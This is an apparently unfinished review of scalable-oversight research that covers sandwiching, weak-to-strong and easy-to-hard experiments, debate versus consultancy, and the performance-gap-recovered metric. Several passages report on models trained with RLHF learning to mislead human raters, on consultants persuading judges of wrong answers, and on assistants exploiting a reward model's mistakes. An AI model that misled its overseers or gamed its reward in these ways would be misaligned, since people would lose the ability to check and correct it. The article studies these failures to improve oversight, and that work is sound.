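# Weak-to-strong, easy-to-hard and sandwiching experiments as templates for research on overseeing superhuman AI

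## The problem the experiments stand in for

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are better than their supervisors at the task. The usual methods of training a language model rely at some point on people who can tell good output from bad, and many researchers expect those methods to work less well as models take on work that people cannot check. Nobody can yet test this directly, so researchers use stand-ins. In sandwiching experiments, non-experts work with a model that has more expertise than they do. In weak-to-strong experiments, a small model supplies the training data for a large one. In easy-to-hard experiments, researchers train a model on easy problems and test it on hard ones. Many groups have since reused these designs with new models, tasks and methods.

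### Training on human judgement

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. An example usually pairs an input with a label, which is the answer the model should give. A film review might be paired with the word "positive", or a chess position with the best move. Researchers call the correct answers ground truth, or gold labels. The supervisor is whoever supplies the labels, and supervisors make mistakes, so their labels can differ from the ground truth. To find out what a model has learned, researchers score it on a held-out test, a set of examples they kept out of the training, because a good score on examples it has already seen may only show that it memorized them.

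Much of what people want from an assistant has no single correct answer, so developers train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the assistant is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that introduced the weak-to-strong design, this works very well as long as people can judge the responses. It stops working, in the paper's example, when an assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Humans could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run.

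If people rated the code anyway, training could reward the assistant for misleading them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: correctness, which is what everybody wants; the human rating, which comes from a person with limited time and ordinary biases; and the reward model's score, which imitates the human rating. Training directly increases only the reward model's score. If people tend to fall for confident, well-built arguments, the reward model has probably learned to favor such arguments too, and the assistant can raise its score by arguing well for wrong answers. Human approval then rises as well, so the training seems to be working to the people in charge.

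That much is hard to dispute, but the evidence on how strong the effect is in ordinary training is shaky. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes per question to judge a model's answers about long stories, before and after the model was trained with RLHF. With a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

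Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attributed much of this to bugs. The training program had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to a few hundred, leaving the model without enough information to answer in 86 to 88% of the examples. The reward model was given none of the story, so there was little to learn except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the pattern of rising reward without rising accuracy disappeared. The original paper's first author told them that the limited information was part of the design, though the paper does not mention it.

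The re-analysis reran only one of the three setups and left out the human study. It also accepts that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues' figures are still a poor guide to the size of that incentive in a normal training run.

Even a model that isn't deceptive may deliver less than it could. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that had absorbed a vast amount of medical writing and could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But by default it continued a prompt the way a random internet user would. People who know less medicine than the model would have trouble getting the better advice out of it, and even more trouble telling whether the advice they got was its best.

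### Why nobody can run the real experiment

The obvious test would be to take a model far more capable than any person, let people train it with their imperfect judgements, and see how it turned out.

In 2022, one reason not to study the oversight of superhuman AI directly was that no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities, as Bowman, Hyun and colleagues pointed out that year in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. That reason has since weakened, at least in parts of mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years.

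These successes don't provide the missing test, however, because a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a formal proof) can replace the answer key. Cotra made the same point about Go. AlphaGo Zero plays better than any human and makes moves that top players might not recognise as good. But nobody has to judge those moves because the rules determine who won, whereas oversight is hard on tasks that have no such signal.

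Even in mathematics, a machine-checked proof leaves questions that people have to judge. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, distinguishes whether a proof is valid from whether the formal statement means what the original question meant and whether the result matters. A machine can settle only the first. El Louadi examined ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with machine-checkable proofs. Weeks later, experts were still arguing over whether the formal statement of one result meant what it was supposed to. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, and the statements that a human had to read came to only 55.6 kilobytes. But those statements contained 218 purpose-built definitions that the mathematical community had not vetted, so the reader has to be an expert.

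The volume of AI-written work is a separate difficulty. On a single day in October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call this industrial pollution and argue that mathematicians will run out of attention long before they run out of manuscripts. Their paper is a polemic, and El Louadi's measurements suggest that formal proofs considerably reduce the backlog. On either account, the people approving the work still need to understand it.

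The problem is worse outside mathematics, where there is usually no checker. If people trained a model far beyond human ability on work they could not evaluate, they would have no way to score the result, because anyone who could score it could have evaluated the work in the first place. Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that researchers will not have ground truth for such tasks. Researchers could wait for mistakes to have consequences in the world, but avoiding those consequences is much of the reason for wanting oversight.

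Researchers also can't rely on practical experience. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a paper from October 2026, reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable-oversight protocols in production, and no known literature on how people could keep overseeing AI systems that write code and run experiments in very large quantities, as automated research would.

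### Three stand-ins

Researchers can work around the missing answer key by choosing a task with known answers, withholding them during training, and using them only to score the results. Cotra proposed doing this with people as the supervisors, and Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version. Burns and colleagues replaced the people with a small model. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses correct labels, but only for easy problems.

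| Design | Weak party | What the experimenters withhold | Who does the scoring | Future situation it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | People who lack the knowledge, skill or time for the task and can use the model's help | Any help from experts, including material the experts have already written | Experts, at the end only; in simplified versions, an existing answer key | People have a capable but untrustworthy AI at hand and no sure way to confirm what it tells them |
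| Weak-to-strong | A small model, whose predictions serve as labels | The ground truth for the examples on which the large model trains | The experimenters, with gold labels on a held-out test | People train a model much more capable than themselves, and their labels contain their own mistakes |
| Easy-to-hard | A supervisor, usually imaginary, who can label only easy problems | Correct labels for the hard problems | The experimenters, with gold labels for hard problems | People can check simple cases and must hope that the training carries over to cases nobody can check |

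The weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard designs model different failings in human overseers. In weak-to-strong experiments the supervisor labels every problem but gets some wrong, while in easy-to-hard experiments it labels only the easy problems and gets them all right. Real overseers will presumably have both failings. Both designs hold the quality of supervision fixed and measure how far the model surpasses it, whereas sandwiching tests ways to improve the supervision, for instance by letting people question the model or hear two sides of a debate.

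All three kinds of experiment rest on the hope that the strong model has already learned the relevant skill in pretraining. If it has, the supervisor only has to draw the skill out, which may take much less knowledge than teaching it.

Hiding the answers is hard in practice. Burns and colleagues checked their results against ground truth many times while improving their methods, which overseers of a superhuman model could not do. As a precaution, they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks. Bowman and colleagues handle the same difficulty by splitting the work into two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model until they are satisfied. In the outer loop, experts grade the outcome, and the researchers revise the technique and try again. The aim is a technique that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because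 with a superhuman model there will be no experts to grade the outcome.

Experts can grade a sandwiching experiment only while the model is worse than they are, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that a technique works on a model that surpasses them. If a technique works in several domains, for people at several levels of ability, without using the experts' knowledge, Cotra sees no particular reason why it should fail when the model goes from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. Extrapolating that far seems reasonable, but the argument is weaker for a model far above the best humans, and Cotra is very unsure what checking would look like in that case.

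### What it would take for the copying to add up

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists often use one solved problem as a model for others. Wray's example, in *Thomas Kuhn The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, is Kepler's elliptical orbit for Mars, which astronomers adapted, with some ingenuity each time, to other planets, moons and comets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, such a model suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and sets the standard by which colleagues judge a solution.

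Other researchers have taken up the oversight experiments in this way. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) follows Burns and colleagues in using a small language model to represent the human and a large one to represent the superhuman system. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the roles from sandwiching, with a user who wants software but cannot fully specify or verify it as the non-expert. Unlike astronomers, who could check Kepler's ellipse against the sky, oversight researchers cannot yet check their model against what it represents. A long list of papers could therefore mean either that knowledge is growing or just that the exercise is popular. Five tests help to distinguish these possibilities.

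1. The effect recurs for independent teams. Rerunning the original code is not enough. Chandna and colleagues got roughly the original training curves when they ran Wen and colleagues' program as it stood, and the opposite result once they had repaired it. An effect should survive a fresh implementation and reasonable changes to the setup.

2. Results are comparable enough to rank methods. Papers in this field often report what share of a gap a method closes, and that share depends on where the gap begins. Suppose a model trained on weak labels scores 76% and the same model trained on ground truth scores 80%. Measured from a weak supervisor at 60%, the method has closed 80% of the gap. Measured from the strong model's own untrained score of 70%, it has closed 60%. Two methods can be ranked only if their authors used the same starting points, or reported enough for a reader to convert.

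3. An explanation predicts new results. Burns and colleagues wrote that strong benchmark scores alone would not earn the trust that high-stakes use requires, and asked for an account of when and why the methods work. Why, for example, did simple training on weak labels do fairly well on language tasks and poorly on reward modelling? This test carries special weight here, since nobody can run the benchmark on the superhuman case. A theory that has correctly predicted surprising results is about the only thing that could justify a forecast there.

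4. Later designs repair flaws that earlier authors named. The original papers make this easy to check, because their authors listed the flaws. Bowman and colleagues let participants talk to a fixed model but not retrain it, and used an answer key in place of experts. They called both choices relaxations, to be removed as it became clearer which techniques showed promise. Burns and colleagues asked others to make the setup resemble the future problem more closely, and to check whether young schoolchildren supervising the strongest current models would give similar results.

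5. Methods work outside the setup. Most of the original tasks have short answers that a program can mark. An oversight method has to cope with long, open-ended work, and with a model that trains hard against whatever judge the method produces. Burns and colleagues proposed a direct trial: take a reward model that has learned from weak labels, optimise an assistant against it, and see whether the assistant improves or merely finds the reward model's mistakes. They also expected successful methods to be useful well before superhuman models arrive, since developers could then align current models with less expert labour.

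## Sandwiching experiments with people as the weak overseers

### From Cotra's proposal to the first experiment

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, where Cotra proposed sandwiching, gives three examples of tasks that a model might do better than one group of people but worse than another. In one, software engineers train a model to write short functions that solve puzzles, and people who can't code then try to get equally good work out of it. In another, people who know very little economics or physics try to match specialists at training a model to answer long questions. In the third, people fluent in only one of two languages try to train a translation model as well as bilinguals could. Cotra guessed that the weaker group would need models that explain technical terms or summarise papers, and ways of splitting a problem among many people.

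The experts' own training run only sets the standard to aim for. In the comments on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra agreed that the non-experts shouldn't use any data from the experts, and regretted not stressing this more. Another commenter worried that the problem would otherwise be too easy, since anyone who wants expert medical advice from GPT-3 can fine-tune it on expert medical advice. A third doubted that the problem was new, since business owners already depend on lawyers whose contracts they can't judge, and people have had centuries to find a good solution.

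Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol with an inner loop for the non-experts and an outer loop for the researchers. The model should perform poorly when simply asked to do the task, but it should already have most of the skill, so that a little fine-tuning or a few good examples would bring it out. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts compare the result with a version of the model that they supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers keep revising the technique until they can say whether any technique of that kind is good enough and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how much harm the failures would do.

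Their own experiment used the simplest technique available, which was to let people chat with the model. One task used MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that kept participants from reading the whole story. A data-labelling company recruited five people for each task. They answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chatbot, then a different 100 without it.

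| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simply asked | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assisted participants scored higher than they did unaided and higher than the model alone. On MMLU, help from the model closed 55% of the gap between an unaided person and the experts. The person and model together closed only 40% of the gap between the best-prompted model and the experts.

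Participants came to trust the chatbot on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some reset the conversation and asked about each answer choice separately to look for contradictions. On the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up. They also became overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and 19% of the answers the group was most confident in were wrong.

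The results come from only eight people, because Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each group. Those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, so they weren't non-experts. Leaving them out makes sense under the design, but it removes people whom the model might have failed to help. Unlike overseers of a superhuman model, participants also learned the right answer after every question. This probably mattered little, as accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

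### Hiding the text from the judge

Experts are expensive, and natural gaps in expertise are hard to measure. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested instead taking people who could do the task and denying them time or some of the facts. The five-minute limit on QuALITY restricted time, while Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) withheld facts in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by hiding the entire story from the judge.

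Here, anyone who has read the story counts as an expert, and the dataset includes the correct answers. The stories are science fiction, so judges can't rely on general knowledge. In 91% of sessions, judges started with a probability within five percentage points of 50%.

The study compared two protocols, debate and consultancy. In debate, two experts who have read the story defend opposite answers, and the judge sees their arguments along with short quotations that the software has checked against the story. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. In consultancy, a single expert defends a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones.

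The experts in the main experiment were people, most of them from New York University's debate team, standing in for a future AI. Judges were right more often after debates than after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 was the expert, apparently because it argued so unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

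In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got debate to work with models as the experts. Their strongest debaters drafted 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. Making debaters more persuasive in this way raised the accuracy of model judges, but making consultants more persuasive lowered it.

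| Experiment | Experts | Judges | Debate | Consultancy, wrong half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models | 76% | 54% |

Without any help, the people in Khan and colleagues' experiment were right 60% of the time and the model judges 48%, so debate clearly helped. But a story suits this kind of experiment unusually well, because the whole text fits in a file and a debater can settle many disputes by quoting a line of it. Khan and colleagues accept that without certified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. A surgeon's judgement can't be checked against a text in this way. The judges were also as capable as the experts in every respect except having read the story,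 so the experiment is a poor model of people supervising something that reasons better than they do.

### Replacing the people as well

Bowman had suggested in 2022 that models could take the place of the non-experts too, which he called artificial sandwiching. (The weak-to-strong experiments also use small models as supervisors, but to supply training labels.) This is attractive because models are cheaper than human judges, who put in over a thousand hours in Khan and colleagues' study. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used only models, so it could cover nine tasks with about five million model calls.

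Samuel Bowman is an author of both earlier debate papers, so the independent test by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind is especially useful evidence. Debate beat consultancy on every task, as long as the consultant was wrong half the time. The team also included tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics and graduate-level science, where the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model. On these tasks, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Debate did help most judges on the hidden-text tasks, but every judge, including the weakest, did better still when it could read the text. Much of debate's earlier success may therefore have come from passing information to someone who lacked it. Kenton and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that developers tune models to answer questions rather than judge debates, and training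 them to judge might change the result.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy using both human and model judges, which allows a direct check on realism. Debate beat consultancy by 10 points when people judged and by 22 when models did, so replacing people with models preserved the ranking but more than doubled the gap.

Newer models come closer to people, at least on average. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% accuracy after debates and an ordinary GPT-4o judge reached 69.8%. Models given human-like personas did better than the people. Debate again beat consultancy for every type of judge. But people and models with equal accuracy may still make different mistakes, and in consultancies the models needed personas to predict people's decisions well. Researchers still have to test skilled, misleading arguments on people to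 learn how people will respond to them.

### Is it better than just trusting the model?

A judge who always agrees with a consultant that is wrong half the time scores 50%, which is easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues say this is probably a weak baseline. Models that people use are right far more than half the time.

They therefore also tested "open consultancy", in which the model defends whichever answer it believes. The model chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. Debate no longer led overall. Judges of the hidden-text questions were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate, and on the other tasks debate matched open consultancy only when the strongest judge was used. Debate still had an important advantage, because judges noticed the model's wrong choices much more often when a second model argued against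 them.

The models and questions were the same in both comparisons, so the baseline must account for the change. Some arithmetic on Michael and colleagues' figures shows why. If the consultant is right a share *p* of the time, then

judge's accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the consultant is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the consultant is wrong).

Judges were 60% accurate when their human consultant argued for the wrong answer, and the overall figure of 74% implies that they were about 88% accurate when the consultant argued for the right one. At those rates, consultancy would beat debate's 84% if consultants were right more than about 86% of the time. This threshold is rough, because judges would presumably trust a consultant more if they knew it was good. Khan and colleagues' results are similar. A model that could read the story picked the right answer 92.5% of the time, compared with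 88% for people judging debates, so those people would probably have done better just to ask the model.

This is a little unfair to debate, which is meant to work on models that might lie. The even split measures how well a method withstands a dishonest expert, while open consultancy measures whether the method is worth the effort when the expert is usually right. A method for supervising powerful models should pass both tests.

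In the first study in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They answered alone, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers had picked questions on which the model was right three times out of four, and told participants that it was right most of the time but not always. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's original answer every time.

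Half of these participants had also read a model's arguments for both answers before chatting. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the benefit was not significant. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, though this finding was exploratory. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern with model judges, in which hearing both sides helps catch errors without improving overall accuracy.

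The second study gave people much more to work with. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer, again right 75% of the time, and then had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. Those with suggestions scored 73%, and those without scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would be useful to a non-expert, so a better assistant might have helped more. But the online research was also disappointing, because it left participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. The researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer for the second wave of participants, but the problem persisted.

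Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) still reports debate's advantage over consultancy on the condition that the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. It also points out that an overseer of a deployed model is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. That person needs to know how a method compares with open consultancy.

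### Why the first participants gained and the later ones didn't

The baseline can't explain everything. Bowman and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues both compared assisted people with the model alone, and got opposite results.

Recchia and colleagues examined the conversations in the 2022 data. On MMLU, conversations averaged 4.5 turns when the participant's final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. A second dataset from the same team showed a larger difference. This suggested to Recchia and colleagues that participants may have simply given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise gone with the model's. If the person and the model know different things, this rule can make them more accurate together than either is alone, even if the person never catches the model in a mistake. Conversation length is weak evidence on its own, since hard questions would produce both long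 conversations and wrong answers.

A rough calculation makes the explanation more plausible. Suppose the person and the model find different questions hard, that whoever knows the answer gets to give it, and that they guess when neither knows. Then

expected error = (person's error × model's error) ÷ (error from pure guessing).

| Experiment | People alone | Model alone | Expected from pooling | Observed together |
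|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | 57.2% | 57.2% | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | 48.6% | 59.2% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 55% | 75% | 77.5% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 73% | 75% | 86.5% | 73–74% |

The assumptions are generous, because people and models often struggle with the same questions and can't always tell which ones they can answer. The near-perfect match on MMLU is partly luck, but it shows that pooling could account for the whole gain. On QuALITY the participants did better than pooling predicts, perhaps because they could check the model's claims against the story. There were only four participants, so this result is suggestive at most.

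The participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study had very little knowledge to pool with the model's. They scored 55% on questions with two options, which means that they knew about 10% of the answers, after correcting for lucky guesses. Pooling could have raised the model's score by 2.5 points at most, and in practice the participants lowered it by four. By the same calculation, Bowman and colleagues' participants knew 43% of the answers on MMLU, where each question had four options.

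The second study is more worrying. The 73% figure for people alone comes from ten extra participants who did the research without seeing any AI answer, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. GPT-4 and people with a search engine were about equally accurate separately, so together they should have done noticeably better than either, even if 86.5% is too much to hope for, but they did no better. One would expect this if participants who had read GPT-4's answer looked for reasons to agree with it.

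The results differ for at least two reasons. The choice of baseline explains most of the disagreement over debate, and the participants' own knowledge probably explains much of the difference between the 2022 experiment and the first of the 2025 studies. The second reason is bad news for oversight, because people will have less and less knowledge to contribute as models improve.

### Supervising longer work

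All of these experiments end with a choice between a few given answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* instead applies sandwiching to writing a website's requirements document, a long text that sets out what the site should do. The user begins with a one-line request. An AI interviewer breaks the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The interviewer revises the tree after each set of answers, and at the end a model writes the document. The score is the share of the user's intended requirements that the document satisfies.

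The method came out ahead with all three models that the researchers tried, but by very different amounts.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no interview | Ordinary chat with the user | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, compares the decision tree with ordinary chat on Gemini. Chat was the weaker of the two baselines there and did worse than not consulting the user at all. The improvement over the coding tool is 19%, and with Claude it is under 4%.

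The researchers also trained the interviewer with reinforcement learning on user feedback, which restores some of the training that Bowman and colleagues left out. Human judges who scored finished websites also preferred those built with the new method.

In the main comparison, however, language models played both the expert and the non-expert. One model graded the documents, and another, DeepSeek-R1, played the user. The researchers checked the simulated user against real interactions, but it could consult a full description of the intended website whenever the interviewer asked a question. A person with a vague idea for a recipe-sharing site has no such description, and may not work out what they want until they see a version they dislike.

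## The original weak-to-strong experiment

Sandwiching experiments need people, who are slow and expensive to recruit. Burns and colleagues replaced them with a small model in an experiment published in December 2023. The small model labeled the training data for a larger one, and the experiment tested how far the larger model could surpass the small one despite the mistakes in its labels.

### The procedure

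All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained, not trained to follow instructions. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in these experiments was a small model from this family, not OpenAI's released GPT-2 model.

For a language task, the experiment goes like this:

1. Split the training examples in half. Examples that share a question or a passage stay in the same half.
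2. Fine-tune a small model on the first half, using ground truth. This is the weak supervisor.
3. Have the weak supervisor label the second half. Its labels are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct.
4. Fine-tune a large model on those labels. This is the strong student, and it never sees the ground truth.
5. Fine-tune a second copy of the large model on ground truth. This is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.
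6. Score all three models on a held-out test, using gold labels.

The 22 language datasets cover subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Burns and colleagues turned them all into yes-or-no questions. They split each multiple-choice question into several examples, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the model has to decide whether that answer is right. The researchers kept the numbers of right and wrong answers about equal, so guessing scores about 50%.

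In the chess task, the model reads the moves of a game so far and predicts the best next move. The small model trained on 50,000 puzzles, then labelled another 50,000 with the move it gave the highest probability. The test set contained a further 5,000 puzzles.

The last task was reward modelling, using the human preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurate their reward models were, and didn't train an assistant with them.

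### Performance gap recovered

The score that almost every later paper uses is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. Training on ground truth would put the large model 20 points above the supervisor, and training on weak labels puts it 12 points above, so PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers exactly would have a PGR of 0. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor, and above 1 if it beats the ceiling.

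PGR divides by the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling, so when that gap is small, a small change in the student's score changes PGR a lot. In every row of this invented example, PGR starts at 0.6 and the student's score then changes by one point.

| Weak supervisor | Strong ceiling | Student | PGR | PGR if the student scores one point less | PGR if the student scores one point more |
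|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 72% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 65% | 63% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 62% | 61.2% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 60% | 60.5% | 60.3% | 0.60 | −1.40 | 2.60 |

A score of 72% on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, even before counting variation between training runs, so an error of one point is not unusual. The supervisor's and ceiling's scores are noisy too. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is *g* points, a one-point error in the student's score moves PGR by 1/*g*. The same error moves PGR in the opposite direction by about (1 − PGR)/*g* if it is in the supervisor's score, and by about PGR/*g* if it is in the ceiling's. Some of the noise cancels because all three models take the same test, but each error's effect on PGR still grows as the gap shrinks.

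This happened to Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained reward models on weak labels and got a PGR of 1,537.5% for one method and −1,315.4% for another, even after averaging accuracy over three runs. A student would reach 1,537.5% if it beat its supervisor by one point and the ceiling beat the supervisor by only 0.065 points. Le and colleagues also report the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor, which is much easier to interpret in such cases.

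On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues reduced the problem by taking the median PGR over the 22 datasets, since one absurd value has little effect on a median. Others leave out datasets where PGR is meaningless. For example, *weak to strong*, a report on an open replication by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, excludes four of 25 datasets because the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect.

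### What plain fine-tuning achieved

With no special technique at all, students outperformed their supervisors in virtually every setting. By how much depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (median) | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes over 40% when the gap is small | PGR falls |
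| ChatGPT reward modelling | Roughly 10%, almost never over 20% | PGR stays low |

The trends in the last column matter at least as much as the levels, because the gap between models and their human overseers widens as models improve. On the language tasks, larger students recovered a larger share of the performance gap when trained by the same supervisor. In chess, that share shrank as students grew. With the smallest supervisors, student accuracy hardly changed while the ceiling kept rising. A team that had tried only one of these tasks might have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about how weak supervision scales.

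The reward-modelling result is the most discouraging, because it comes from the task that RLHF uses. In the 2023 version, Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without further work "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. In the 2024 conference version, they wrote only that it "may". The softer wording seems right, because the result comes from one company's preference data and they trained no assistant on the resulting reward models.

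A positive PGR doesn't guarantee that the training helped, because PGR measures improvement over the supervisor, not over the untrained student. OpenAI's pretraining data included chess games between players rated 1800 or higher, so the models could often find a good move before any fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues measured this zero-shot baseline and found that strong students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles. Suppose the supervisor scores 20%, the untrained large model 45% and the ceiling 70%. A student that scores 40% has a PGR of 0.4, even though training on the weak labels lowered its score by five points.

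Burns and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven of the language tasks. Most models did poorly when prompted, but prompting the largest with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on ground truth on many tasks. When the five examples had weak labels, the largest students still matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Much of what these models knew about the tasks was evidently quite easy to draw out, which makes the high PGRs on language tasks less impressive than they first appear.

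### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

It's a little surprising that students surpass their supervisors at all, because training rewards them for matching the weak labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a student should learn to predict its supervisor perfectly, and PGR should be zero. The gains therefore depend on the student not fully learning to imitate its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues found that students do begin to imitate their supervisors' errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy on the ground truth often rose at first and then began to drop well before the student had been through the data once. When the gap was small, accuracy typically rose throughout training. Models usually overfit by memorizing examples they see repeatedly, but in the large-gap cases the student was fitting patterns in its supervisor's errors.

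Students also agreed with their supervisors too often. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must make the same mistake on at least 10% of the questions. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Oddly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, though they have more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues confirmed with artificial errors that the results depend greatly on how easily a student can predict its supervisor's errors.

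To measure how much overfitting hurt the student's performance, the researchers took its score at the point in training when it did best on the ground truth. They call this "cheating", because an overseer without ground-truth labels couldn't do it. It added about 5 percentage points to PGR on reward modelling. On the language tasks, it added 15 points compared with the end of training, and 10 points compared with a rule that needs no ground truth and stops training according to how well the student predicts weak labels on held-out examples. These figures are probably a bit too high, since the best score on a noisy curve is partly due to luck.

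Later work supports the diagnosis. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report that strong models overfit significantly to wrong labels when they learn mathematics from weaker ones. They add that discarding the wrong labels may lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student poor at hard problems. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) mathematically analyzes a small neural network that learns from an even simpler one. With abundant data, the student surpasses its supervisor early in training, then gets worse if training continues. When data are scarce, but not extremely so, the student can train to the end and still generalize well. The analysis covers only highly simplified networks and data, but it reproduces the rise and fall in performance that Burns and colleagues saw in language models.

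### The confidence loss

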